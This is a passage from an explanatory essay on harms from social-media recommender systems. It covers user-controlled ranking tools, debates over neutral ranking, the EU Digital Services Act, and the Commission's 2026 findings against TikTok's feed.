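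The harm scores used earlier can't represent this kind of harm because they add up harm one item at a time, so one person who sees twenty dieting videos counts the same as twenty people who see one each. A designer would need a limit on repetition, or a separate measure for the people most exposed. YouTube has tried the second approach. Cunningham and colleagues cite a paper on a change meant to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users watched, instead of reducing the average.

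Testing whether such protections work raises its own ethical problem, because people in the control group can be left exposed, without their knowledge, to a risk the company already suspects. Martin reports, citing Bloomberg, that TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case doesn't show that the protections would have saved him.

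Critics of demoting lawful posts can argue that "lawful but harmful" has no agreed boundary, so whoever draws it gains power over what people see. Legislators define illegal content in public, but a demotion can rest on a threshold that nobody outside the company knows. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) quotes TikTok's 2025 risk report, which states only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. An author whose videos lost their audience could therefore check neither TikTok's threshold nor the Commission's methods. The objection has less force against a limit on repetition that applies to every subject, because nobody has to judge a particular video harmful to apply it.

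### Letting users choose

Kolluri and colleagues take a different approach. They argue that no single set of values suits a whole platform, so users should choose their own. Their browser extension, Alexandria, offers 78 values drawn from six published lists. Users give each value they care about a positive or negative weight, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses it, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The extension then sorts about 70 posts at a time by:

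score = Σ rating_v × weight_v

If a user weights "cheerful" at 1 and "spam, reposts, bots" at −0.5, a very cheerful but slightly spammy post scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The formula doesn't include relevance, although X has already chosen the 70 posts partly for predicted engagement.

In interviews with 12 people, ten preferred the full library to a single list of values. Another 257 people used the extension for ten minutes and reranked their feeds about seven times on average. Those with the full library most often promoted knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. But the choice of values on offer influenced what people appeared to want. Participants who saw only one list containing "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with all 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group used more specific values instead, such as tolerance. Whoever chooses which values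 to offer therefore keeps some of the control that the tool is meant to give users. The researchers also had to leave out "diversity of content", because no single post can be diverse.

Users of Bonsai, a system for Bluesky, describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into sources and rules. Users can edit these and set how much relevance, recency and popularity count. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 15 people over several weeks. The participants found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but some struggled with the effort, and their feedback suggested combining such feeds with engagement ranking. The study can't show how many ordinary users would keep building feeds, because its sample was small and made up of people willing to build one.

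Evidence from large platforms suggests that few users would adjust ranking controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with methods such as prompts and more visible controls, but participation can still be low after such an increase if it starts very low.

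These figures support the best objection to user choice, that most people will get the platform's default, which someone else still has to choose. People can also choose feeds that harm others. A user who enjoys attacks on a minority might give them a high weight, and the people under attack would have no say. User choice is more convincing for harms that fall mainly on the viewer, but even then, someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos.

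### Can a ranking be neutral?

A third view is that platforms should rank posts by what users want and not try to change their political attitudes. People who hold this view see reducing affective polarisation as a political aim. They can argue that some anger at opponents is justified, and that a company that reduces it may be protecting whoever is in power. A company that can make people warmer towards the other party could also use the same tools to influence how they vote. Users may also have a worse experience for the sake of a goal they never chose, as they did to a slight degree with two of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Meta moved towards this position in January 2025, when it stopped reducing political content by default.

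Even people who want less polarisation have to decide how to measure it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (Papachristou and Kleinberg, 2025) models a network of liberal and conservative blogs in which each blog's stated opinion is an average of its own private view and its neighbours' opinions. The spread of opinions fell to about a tenth of its starting level, so polarisation looked low, but the resulting consensus depended heavily on which group's private opinions went into it. A designer who aimed only to lower polarisation might therefore help one side to dominate.

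The strongest argument against the third view is that someone must choose the ranking weights, and every choice has political effects. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ordinary algorithm shifted people's priorities towards issues that Republicans emphasise. Chronological order isn't neutral either, since it raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook.

But designers don't have to aim for a particular political effect. A platform could give replies less weight because they are poor evidence of what users want, regardless of the effect on polarisation. Many people who object to steering could accept that change, and it might still reduce hostility.

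### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, draws on parts of all three positions. Four of its articles matter most for recommender systems:

| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except most small firms | Explain in plain language the main factors behind recommendations, why some count more than others, and how users can change them |
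| 34 | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess serious risks to society at least once a year, including those from the design of recommender systems |
| 35 | The same very large services | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | The same very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling |

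Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A list of the most popular videos in a country would avoid it, so the alternative that Article 38 gives users is not necessarily less harmful. The low use of controls also suggests that few users will switch. Under Article 27, a platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them easily, in the part of the site where the recommendations appear.

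Article 34 covers illegal content as well as harm to elections, public debate, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. It also covers threats to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A platform must therefore consider both the harm its recommendations do and the harm that demoting lawful speech could do. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one possible measure against these risks.

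None of the four articles sets a maximum for harmful exposure or a minimum for relevance. A platform and a regulator therefore could not settle whether a ranking is acceptable from its nDCG alone, whether that stayed at 0.95 or fell to 0.80. They would have to argue about what is proportionate and effective.

Article 28 adds a duty to ensure a high level of safety for children. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest ways to meet it, including changing recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026).

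### Enforcement up to late 2026

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it took the preliminary view that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main "For You" feed. That month it also issued preliminary findings against personalised recommendations and other features on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

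The findings of 6 November covered the ranking itself in more depth. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators had used internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin reports that they concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

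Isola adds that TikTok's evidence doesn't measure the right thing. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "medium", partly because of the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But its system for breaking up runs of similar videos deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether someone still gets five sad videos in a row. Isola proposes judging such a system by how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok has not published how much repetition it tolerates.

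The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. That would change the relevance score, so an nDCG floor of 0.95 would protect stated wishes rather than predicted engagement. The evidence on user controls suggests that many people would never state their wishes, so TikTok would have to guess them.

TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can still challenge the evidence or offer changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026) reports that the proceedings have no fixed deadline and that those against Meta were also still open in November.

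The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Children aged 13 to 15 could use social media only through accounts set up by their guardians, for at most one hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. This cap would limit how long a child watches, but not how much of that time is spent on harmful videos.
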